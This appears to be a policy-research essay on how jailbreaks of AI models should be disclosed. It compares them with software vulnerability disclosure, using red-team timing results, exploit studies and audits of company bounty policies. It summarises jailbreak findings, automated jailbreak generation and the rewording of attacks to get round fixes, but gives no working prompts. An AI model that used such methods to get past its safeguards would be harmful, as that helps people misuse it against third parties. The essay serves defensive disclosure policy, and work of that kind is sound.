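Testers at governments and companies sometimes publish the hours they spent on a jailbreak. In April 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request AISI tried, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on the reporting of security flaws. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

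Later models have not taken much longer to jailbreak. According to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's documentation, AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, writes that AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, sometimes within hours.

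In Anthropic's best published result, Cunningham and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside testers had spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on a new set of classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three earlier versions had gone through similar tests.

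| Tester | What they tested | Subject | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's outside testers | Earlier classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Weapons of mass destruction | Four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours on average |
| Anthropic's outside testers | Second version, on Claude Opus 4 | Weapons of mass destruction | One universal jailbreak, after 100 hours |
| Anthropic's outside testers | Third version, on Claude Opus 4 | Weapons of mass destruction | No universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty programme found some |
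| Anthropic's outside testers | Version of January 2026, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Weapons of mass destruction | No universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours; one serious flaw, after 30 hours |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Universal jailbreak after six hours |

The January 2026 result depends partly on a strict definition. A jailbreak counted as universal in this test only if it drew answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The one serious flaw drew answers to more than five. Elsewhere in the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the target questions, and by that definition the testers apparently did find one, in 30 hours. Failing to find a universal jailbreak also doesn't show that none exists. The bounty hunters did not find one for the third version, but more expert testers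 did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

CNAS treats January as a high point for defenders. In February, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and CNAS says it made jailbreaks easier to find again. The technique may well explain some of the short times that followed, but the subject being tested also makes a large difference. The January tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, while the six-hour result concerned hacking, where a company has to allow a great deal of legitimate security work that looks similar. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports AISI times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

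### Rediscovery by experts, and what it leaves open about novices

Short times to find a jailbreak suggest that experts will often find jailbreaks independently, which weakens the case for an embargo. But the published hours measure how long it takes to find any jailbreak, and an embargo on a particular jailbreak ends early only if somebody finds that one or a close variant.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice between embargo and immediate publication can depend on the hours needed to find a jailbreak. Suppose ten outside experts each spend five hours a week on the same model, or about seven hours a day in total. If a jailbreak takes six hours to find, the group finds about one a day. If one find in twenty is close enough to the embargoed jailbreak to count as a rediscovery, the average wait for rediscovery is about 17 days. In the exposure model, immediate publication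 is better whenever that wait is below about 69 days. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find, the wait is 280 days, and the embargo is better unless the diffusion lag exceeds about 14 days.

The example may overstate the case for immediate publication when jailbreaks are easy to find, because AISI's testers are probably faster than most outsiders. They have long practice and their own tools, and presumably do not have to worry about the company closing their accounts.

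An embargo on an easy jailbreak may achieve little even if nobody rediscovers it. When experts can find a new jailbreak every day, suppliers can give low-skill users a different one. Keeping one jailbreak secret helps only if the substitutes are scarce or noticeably worse.

The time an expert takes to find a jailbreak reveals little about how long a novice would take. A search that takes an expert six hours might take a beginner weeks, or the beginner might never succeed. Pasting in a finished jailbreak takes a minute, however long it took to find. A published prompt therefore spares a novice the entire search, which gets longer as safeguards improve. Stronger safeguards make universal jailbreaks rarer, but they also make the decision to publish each one more important.

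Automated search could narrow the gap between novices and experts. So far, its only known users are specialists who understand the safeguards they are testing. If somebody packaged such a tool for general use, a novice could generate a new jailbreak after each fix. An embargo on any single prompt would then offer much less protection, and the embargo would have to cover the search tool.

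## What the record of software vulnerabilities shows about disclosure

No known study has measured misuse before and after somebody publishes a jailbreak. For about twenty years, researchers have used decoy computers, antivirus reports and network sensors to compare attacks on flaws in ordinary software before and after publication. Their results help test two assumptions behind the exposure model: that publicity makes companies hurry, and that publication brings in people who would not otherwise have attacked.

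### Whether publicity speeds up fixes

In the model's main example, a company has 20 days to fix a public jailbreak and 60 days to fix a secret one. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined whether disclosure affects how soon software vendors release patches. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) summarises an early version of that work, which combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. The early version concluded that vendors patch sooner when flaws are disclosed early, and faster when CERT discloses them. A deadline from a respected coordinator may therefore lead a company to act sooner than a post from a stranger would.

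The raw data are less encouraging. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted how long flaws from 2001–2003 went unpatched and remarked that the curves contradict the popular belief that public pressure speeds up patching. But publicly and privately disclosed flaws may differ in other ways, such as severity. If finders publish minor flaws and report dangerous ones privately, vendors will fix the private ones first because they are dangerous. A statistical model can adjust for severity, unlike a simple plot.

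Publicity does not guarantee a fix either. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, cite research by Frei that found both Microsoft and Apple had flaws still unpatched 180 days after disclosure. Some of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested still worked after months online. The assumption that publicity shortens the average time to a fix is reasonable, but none of this evidence supports the threefold difference in the example.

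### Attacks before and after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang counted attacks on 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They matched the recorded traffic to 328 randomly chosen flaws, which they classed as secret, published without a patch, or patched. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328, including some that were still secret.

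Three methods suggested that publication increases attacks, but their results for patches conflicted. In a simple before-and-after comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a published flaw removed 0.48. In a regression that compared each flaw with itself over time, publication added only 0.11 attacks, and a patch added another 0.17. When Arora and colleagues also allowed for the time since each event, a patch for a known flaw prevented about 31 attacks a day, which is hard to reconcile with raw averages of less than one. The direction of the publication effect is therefore more credible than any estimate of its size.

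On average, the first attack came 16 days after a vulnerability was published with a patch, and 40 days after one was published without a patch. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn from patches, which show them what the vendor changed.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) analyzed 2.4 billion alerts from systems that monitor the networks of 960 firms for attacks. They compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws first reported through limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the target population. The total number of attacks was about the same, because the attacks also ended sooner.

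In a post for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer from the earlier end of attacks that full disclosure also speeds up defences, since attackers abandon methods that have stopped working. They therefore do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. But the same number of attacks may do more harm if they come earlier, because early attacks probably reach more unprotected computers. Ransbotham and Mitra also warn that poorer or less sophisticated groups may suffer most.

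Full disclosure also had a larger effect when finders were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may target these periods because security staff are overloaded. If the same is true of jailbreaks, publishing one would be riskier when many others are being reported than when there are few reports.

Bilge and Dumitraș studied zero-day flaws, which attackers exploit before anyone discloses them publicly. Using antivirus data from 11 million Windows computers between 2008 and 2011, they identified 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* gives a median of eight months and describes the durations as lower bounds, because earlier attacks may have gone unrecorded.

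While they were secret, 15 of the 18 flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks, measured by counting distinct malicious files, rose as much as 100,000-fold. Some of those files may be repackaged copies, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that copying explains the whole increase. More likely, many other criminals added a proven attack to their own malware.

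This pattern makes Rescorla's test for disclosure harder to pass. If secret attacks did a hundredth as much damage as public ones, disclosure would reduce the expected damage only if criminals had at least a 99% chance of finding the flaw themselves. But a count of files or computers is a poor measure of damage. The Stuxnet worm used four zero-day flaws against industrial control systems, where a single successful attack can matter more than thousands of infected home computers. Bilge and Dumitras also looked only at flaws that attackers had already found, so their data can't be used to estimate how often attackers miss one.

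### How well coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure is meant to get the fix to users before attackers learn of the flaw. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) checked how often this happened for 63 flaws. They rented a constantly changing set of cloud servers, which received traffic at five million internet addresses between March 2021 and March 2023. They then compared the dates of the first attacks with the dates of announcements and fixes.

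Their measure of success comes from a CERT model, which lists pairs of events that should happen in a certain order, such as a fix before an attack. Some pairs will fall in the right order by luck, so the model calculates "skill" as

skill = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

If a pair would be in the right order half the time by chance but is in that order three quarters of the time, the skill is 0.5. Pauley and colleagues found that disclosure did better than chance but worse than in earlier data from Microsoft alone. A vendor with a well-run security team is therefore a poor guide to the whole industry, and the same may be true of AI companies.

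By the strict count of events, disclosure worked only 56% of the time. When Pauley and colleagues counted attack traffic, they estimated that filtering rules could have stopped 95% of it, assuming that firms install new rules automatically. These rules detect known attacks without repairing the flaw, much as an AI company's classifier can block a jailbreak without changing the model. Pauley and colleagues therefore want the makers of filtering rules to receive details before the public does.

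### What released attack code adds

The honeypot study found no significant link between the availability of exploit code (a program that carries out an attack) and the number of attacks, but it was very unlikely to detect one. The analysis gave nearly every attacked flaw its own baseline, which left little variation for the code to explain, and it counted written instructions as code.

Later evidence suggests that some attackers wait for code. In six countries, the security company Trustwave ran honeypots that imitated five business products. According to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*, botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, adopted published demonstration code within weeks. Their operators resemble low-skill users, although running a botnet takes some skill.

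Most released exploit code has not led to a known attack. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, of which 19%, or about 4,100, had public or working exploit code. The company tracked 239 flaws under active attack. Even if all 239 had exploit code, attackers had so far used only about 6% of the 4,100.

Attackers can also exploit flaws without public code. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, reports that about a third of the flaws used by ransomware gangs in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. It also counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025. AI-generated demonstration code accounted for much of the growth in exploits, and some of it did not work. A novice who can't tell working code from broken code may gain little from the additional exploits.

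### How quickly attackers now exploit flaws

Published figures for the time from disclosure to attack range from negative, meaning the attack came first, to several months. *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's Mandiant unit (Kutscher, 2026), estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available. Google's earlier averages were 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

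The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's public disclosure to its exploitation. Rapid7's average was three days in the third quarter of 2026, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). VulnCheck counts from the publication of the flaw's entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue. Its figures come from *State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

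| Source | Flaws counted | Starting point | Time to exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2025 data | Release of the patch | Mean of −7 days |
| Pogorelec, on Rapid7's data | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026 | Public disclosure | Mean of 3 days; 71% within a week |
| VulnCheck and Garrity | 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 | CVE entry | Median of 120 days; 29% by the day of publication |
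| Garrity | 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 | CVE entry | Median of 80 days; 23% by the day of publication |

A few long-running secret attacks can make the average time from patch to exploitation negative. If attackers exploit nine flaws 15 days after the patch and a tenth flaw 205 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though nine of the ten patches came before the attacks. VulnCheck's medians are much longer partly because they include old flaws that attackers began exploiting late.

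All four rows also leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. Garrity reports that the number of newly exploited flaws in early 2026 was 1.4% of the number published, which implies that about 35,000 were published. Roughly 116, or about one in 300, had been exploited by the day of publication. The true share is higher because some attacks go unnoticed. Even so, a negative average does not mean that attackers already know about most flaws when a researcher reports them.

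AI shortens this time by helping attackers find flaws, work out what a patch fixes, and write the exploit. Even a hint may be enough for AI to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found it before the public patch. If agents can do the same with jailbreaks, a paper that names the weakness but withholds the prompt might reveal more than intended.

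Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of both discovery and exploitation. The change is clearer for discovery. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45%, while the number newly exploited rose by 10%. About 200 new flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, similar to the number in 2024 and 2025. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked. Most of the fall in Google's average had also happened by 2024, before AI agents could do much of this work.

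Users install patches far more slowly than attackers exploit flaws. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Much of the exposure in ordinary software therefore comes after the vendor has released a patch.

### The dispute over embargoes for flaws found with AI

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for large open-source projects, asked other maintainers on the oss-security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense. The message, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), described a flood of reports from people using language models. Stanley was "sorely tempted" to presume that others could trivially find any flaw a model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

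Stanley also worried that AI services could leak secret flaws. Companies that run these services may train later models on what users type, so a flaw could reappear in an answer to someone else. The leak could come from the finder who used a model to discover the flaw, or from a maintainer who asked one to write the fix or the public warning. Stanley therefore thought maintainers should write fixes and warnings without AI while an embargo lasts.

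Another participant, Lucas Holt, wrote that anyone who goes public should at least use their AI to supply a possible patch. Stanley agreed in a follow-up and gave practical reasons for openness. The projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but handling so many reports privately was causing accidental disclosures. Maintainers had come to rely on AI and resisted working without it. Public reports would let more volunteers help with fixes.

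Colleagues who favoured the existing system answered that:

- some business contracts with AI companies promise that models will not learn from a customer's prompts or pass details to other customers
- new data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than a 90-day embargo
- AI searches are slow and expensive, so calling a flaw easy to find because a model found it amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw

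If the six-month estimate is right, a leak through training would usually come too late to matter. Stanley doubted that the delay was the same everywhere or would last. A contract offers some protection, but only if the company keeps its promise and the maintainer uses the covered service rather than a personal account.

The difficulty of finding a flaw is a weaker argument for keeping it private, because a search that would take one person a lot of work may still be likely to succeed when thousands of people are searching. The harm from rediscovery depends on who finds the flaw. Another maintainer or an honest researcher does no harm by rediscovering it privately, whereas publication reveals it to every attacker at once. Private handling can therefore protect users even when rediscovery is common, provided that most people who find the flaw are honest and keep quiet.

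In Garrity's data, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. If criminals were routinely finding the same flaws with the same models, we might expect a higher rate. The comparison is rough because the count includes only known attacks, many of the flaws were new, and finders had presumably reported most of them to people who could fix them.

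Stanley advised colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with AI services during necessary ones. In May, Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, wrote on the list that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run the internet's address system "seem to agree" with Stanley's original suspicion. Anyone can search these projects' open code for flaws and propose repairs. Outsiders cannot repair a closed AI model, so a company that made jailbreak reports public would get much less help.

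### Where the comparison with jailbreaks fails

An AI company's fix for a jailbreak may leave the underlying weakness in place, so it is more like the filtering rules that Pauley and colleagues studied than a software patch. The company can release it quickly and stop the published attack, but variations of that attack could still work.

A correct software patch tends to last, but after OpenAI's update in November 2023, rewording some of the most effective jailbreaks restored much of their success. A fixed date for ending an embargo suits a patch, but it suits a jailbreak only if the company has tested variations of the reported text as well as the text itself.

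When one software flaw affects several vendors, the cause is often a component they share. After Log4Shell, every affected vendor could start its repair from a corrected version of the logging software. The same jailbreak can work on models from different companies even when the models share no code. A coordinator can warn those companies but cannot supply a common patch, so each company has to develop and test its own defence.

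Chance also plays a larger part in jailbreaks. A working exploit often succeeds every time on an unpatched computer, while the same prompt may fail once and work on the next attempt. Skilled attackers succeeded about half the time in ten attempts, according to the International AI Safety Report. If each attempt had the same independent chance p, then

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p ≈ 6.7%.

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A fix that halved the success rate of each attempt would reduce that chance to about 29%, and the attacker could get back to 50% by making about 20 attempts. This may overstate the benefit of the fix, because real attackers learn from their failures. "Fixed" therefore has to mean that the success rate is low enough after many attempts, and banning accounts that keep trying becomes part of the fix.

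When an AI company runs a model on its own servers, users have nothing to install, so the 87-day wait for patches disappears. This is the clearest advantage AI companies have over software vendors, and it makes short embargoes more practical. Businesses that run their own copies of a model, or put their own filters around one, may still have to update them.

Downloaded open-weight models are more like old routers that no longer get updates, so no fix will arrive to end an embargo. But publishing a jailbreak for these models may do little additional harm, because users can remove the trained refusals without one. The harm could be worse if an attack found on an open-weight model also works on well-defended commercial models. An embargo could still give the companies that run those models time to prepare.

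Disclosing a software flaw also warns the people at risk. A firm that uses the software can switch it off or watch for intruders, even before a patch exists. The victims of a jailbreak are usually third parties, such as the target of a scam that a chatbot helped write, and knowing about the jailbreak does not help them. Other AI companies and researchers are the main outsiders who can act on a public jailbreak, and the person who found it can often tell them privately.

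### Which findings carry over

| Finding about software | Models on company servers | Downloaded open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors fix flaws sooner under public pressure | Probably carries over, but the company may rush out a narrow fix | Applies to new versions only |
| Full disclosure makes attacks start sooner and spread further | Probably carries over, especially for a finished prompt | Carries over only where users have not already removed the refusals |
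| Attacks after full disclosure also end sooner | Carries over if the fix stops variations | Does not carry over |
| Attackers learn from patches | Mostly does not carry over, because the changes are hidden | Could carry over if attackers compare two versions |
| Exposure continues while users delay installation | Does not carry over | Carries over, with no end date |
| Mass attackers adopt released code within weeks | Probably carries over, and faster for prompts that need no installation | Probably carries over, but the code may add little |

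Software researchers could establish these findings because anyone can set up a honeypot and wait for attacks. Jailbreak attempts go to the AI company's own servers, so outsiders cannot count them in the same way. A company could repeat Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison by using its own logs to compare jailbreaks disclosed in full with those reported privately first. It could track how soon attempts begin, how many accounts make them and when they stop. It would have to match jailbreaks of similar strength, because people who find jailbreaks may be more willing to publish the weak ones.

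## Audits of how AI companies and researchers handle jailbreak reports

A company can compare private reports with full disclosure only if people can report jailbreaks privately. Academics have audited the reporting rules that AI companies publish, and professional testers have described what happened when they tried to follow them. This evidence shows what companies permit but not whether reporting reduces misuse, because policies do not record how many reports a company received, how quickly it acted on them, or who would otherwise have used the jailbreak.

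### Reporting policies at 264 companies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of makers of AI models, apps, coding assistants, data science platforms and other AI products. They searched bug bounty platforms, a directory of security contacts and the web for each company's policy. The final version, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, follows policies up to August 2025.

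The audit found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Model makers did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Of the data science platforms, 68% had none.

The table shows how many policies accept or exclude some common types of AI flaw. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads, such as a web page, to make the AI act against its user. Model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers.

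| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, so the low acceptance rate comes from eight companies that exclude them. Far more policies do not mention jailbreaks at all, which makes it hard to tell how those companies would handle a report. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has fixed a prompt injection although its policy does not mention AI flaws, so a company may still act on a report its policy does not cover. But someone with a dangerous jailbreak cannot know that in advance. Piao and colleagues also could not see the terms of ten private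 bounty programmes.

They compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies, and with papers from four leading security conferences (260 in the abstract, 359 in the description of the method). Toxic or discriminatory content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. Companies and academics both concentrated on technical attacks. The comparison does not show how many incidents involved a jailbreak, because the incidents came largely from news coverage and public submissions, and the categories mostly describe the harm rather than the method.

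Companies tended to update their policies after academics had published attacks. The first academic model extraction attack appeared in 2016. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first companies to say they accepted reports of such attacks. The delay was much shorter for attacks on chatbots. At least 20 companies revised their rules on AI flaws in 2024, so some of the counts are probably out of date.

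### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

When companies explained why they excluded an AI flaw, eight said it had no demonstrable effect on security and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said they could not reliably reproduce such flaws, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch them. These counts cover every type of AI flaw, not just jailbreaks.

The objection about security follows from how security teams define a flaw. An ordinary vulnerability lets an attacker harm the company or its customers, whereas Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Piao and colleagues make a similar point about spell-checkers, noting that nobody expects their makers to prevent them from correcting the grammar of abusive messages. That comparison works for a chatbot that writes something rude, but it is much weaker for a model that helps someone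 attack a network or build a weapon, because the victim is outside the session and the model has given far more help than a grammar correction.

A company can deal with poor reproducibility by setting a threshold for how often an attack must work. When OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it agreed to accept attacks that hijack a customer's AI agent if they work at least half the time. It excluded jailbreaks from the programme, but a company could set a similar threshold for them.

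Google has the most developed argument against paying for jailbreak reports. Google (2023) listed jailbreaks in a user's own session as out of scope, and the company kept them out when it launched a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google does not consider a reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the company as saying that fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but they disagree because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

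Both sides may be right, because a complete fix may take years of research, but a company still needs to hear about new jailbreaks so that it can block them in the meantime. Google's argument is therefore stronger against treating a jailbreak as an ordinary bug than against having a proper channel for reports.

Google asks for jailbreak reports to be sent through the feedback buttons in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down, but they got no acknowledgement and could not describe the method behind the answer. A separate form for illegal content carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. These tools may work for a single offensive answer, but they are a poor way to report a universal jailbreak.

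### What the largest model makers accept

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only leading model makers with specific programmes for jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The programmes' terms vary even within one company.

| Programme | Who can report a jailbreak | Payment | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general bug bounty | Anyone, by email, although jailbreaks are out of scope | None promised | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
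| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biological weapons | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | Covered by an NDA |

Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to email enough detail to replicate them, according to the general policy it posted on the bounty platform HackerOne on May 7, 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, at least in Anthropic's case, when they write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to send a jailbreak. However, it is unclear from the policy whether Anthropic's promises to people who report software flaws, such as an acknowledgement within three business days, also apply to jailbreaks sent by email.

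Anthropic has run invitation-only programmes for its classifiers since at least May 2025 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The hacking programme for Fable 5 is much more open. Participants sign no NDA, and Anthropic explicitly lets them report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the hacking programme after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. The subject may also matter, because evidence that a weapons jailbreak works can include dangerous instructions, which gives a company a better reason to control who handles it.

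OpenAI has moved partway towards a permanent channel. In April 2026 it offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. The programme covers only biology, and applicants still need approval. Other work may pay better. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's bug bounty can earn that amount.

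Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, along with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One case does not show how the company treats reports in general, and it may have acted without replying. But a finder who gets no reply has to decide when to publish without knowing whether the problem has been fixed.

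In the exposure model, a private report helps only if the company acts on it. In the main example, with a diffusion lag of two days, expected exposure is 8.2 days under a 60-day embargo and 18 days under immediate publication. But if the company ignores the report, and any leak during the embargo, until the finder publishes on day 60, and only then starts its 20-day fix, expected exposure under the embargo rises to about 27 days, longer than under immediate publication.

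### Secrecy and grading in bounty programmes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that bounty NDAs have no end date. Anthropic's agreement for its weapons-related bounty programme forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) places "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA. Participants therefore may not be allowed to disclose that a jailbreak existed, even after it has stopped working.

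Companies have good reason for some of this secrecy, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. A working prompt is dangerous until the company blocks it, and the model's answers may remain dangerous afterwards. Banning a general description of a jailbreak that no longer works is harder to justify, because the ban then mainly protects the company's reputation. A company can still reasonably ask for time to test variations of the jailbreak before it lifts the ban.

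Anthropic gives other companies much less time when it reports a flaw to them. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026), Anthropic cut the delay before it discloses other organisations' software flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Jailbreaks may need longer deadlines because they are harder to fix completely, but that does not justify an unlimited embargo.

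NDAs are also a problem when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the bounty agreements do not clearly allow a participant to warn a second company. If the first company does not warn the others, they remain exposed. Someone who does not join a bounty program can warn every company, but gives up the payment and may not find the right contact at each one.

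The companies also grade the jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they do not publish. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a jailbreak that one company treats as critical may seem minor to another. A company that promotes its safeguards also has a reason to rate a report as less serious. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. It finds that they listen but dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetables for fixing the problems. OpenAI did publish the conditions for its $25,000 prize, but it awards smaller prizes for partial success at its own discretion.

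Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from engaging with jailbreak reports at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave present no case in which a company ignored a jailbreak for that reason.

Their account is the most detailed description of these programmes by people who report jailbreaks, but their claims about companies' motives call for caution because they have a stake in the dispute. Gleave's organisation and Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, would gain from more public credit, looser contracts and year-round paid reporting. They also suggest that critical comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on the forum Hacker News may be an early sign of skilled testers opting out, but the comments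 do not show how many jailbreaks go unreported because of an NDA.

### What protects a researcher from being sued

Companies can encourage reports by offering a safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of those that don't. The higher figure may be partly because better-resourced companies tend to write more complete policies on every subject.

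A safe harbour for security research does not necessarily cover jailbreaks. In its general policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in good faith. But the company alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and it lists jailbreaks as out of scope for the programme. Someone who emails a jailbreak report as instructed could reasonably argue that the promise applies, but could not be certain. The promise covers only legal action by Anthropic. It does not mention account bans, and no company can promise that another company or a prosecutor won't take action against a researcher.

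Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten US state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills regulate developers rather than researchers, and none contains a safe harbour for security research done with an AI model's help. Such research mostly uses AI to look for flaws elsewhere rather than attacking the AI itself, but the lack of a safe harbour may make people hesitate to do either.

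Other laws offer more limited help. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that exemptions to US copyright law allow some research on protected systems. In the European Union, the NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to have a process for coordinated disclosure, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software makers. A duty to receive reports does not in itself give immunity to the people who send them. European and international policy initiatives promote immunity for researchers, but only for those who stay within an authorised disclosure framework. A jailbreaker may fall outside such a framework if the company's terms forbid the test and its reporting policy excludes the result.

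As of late 2026, the clearest protection for someone who jailbreaks a commercial model is the company's own promise, where it has made one. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) want developers to make that promise explicit. They announced a paper with 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which provides legal wording that companies could copy into their policies, a checklist for testers, a standard report form and a design for bounties that cover more than security flaws. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers now report nothing or tell only one of the affected companies.

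### Rules that researchers set for themselves

Researchers can choose to warn companies before publishing even when no law or contract requires it, and some professional evaluators have put this in writing. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires organisations that independently test AI systems to publish a disclosure policy and follow it.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which studies and tests AI systems, sorts its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. It tells developers about security vulnerabilities before the public. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be clearly undesirable, give malicious users meaningful help towards causing harm soon, and have a specific fix that the developer could feasibly make. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks in this category, along with safeguard weaknesses related to serious hacking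 or biological risks. It treats most other safeguard weaknesses as behavioural flaws.

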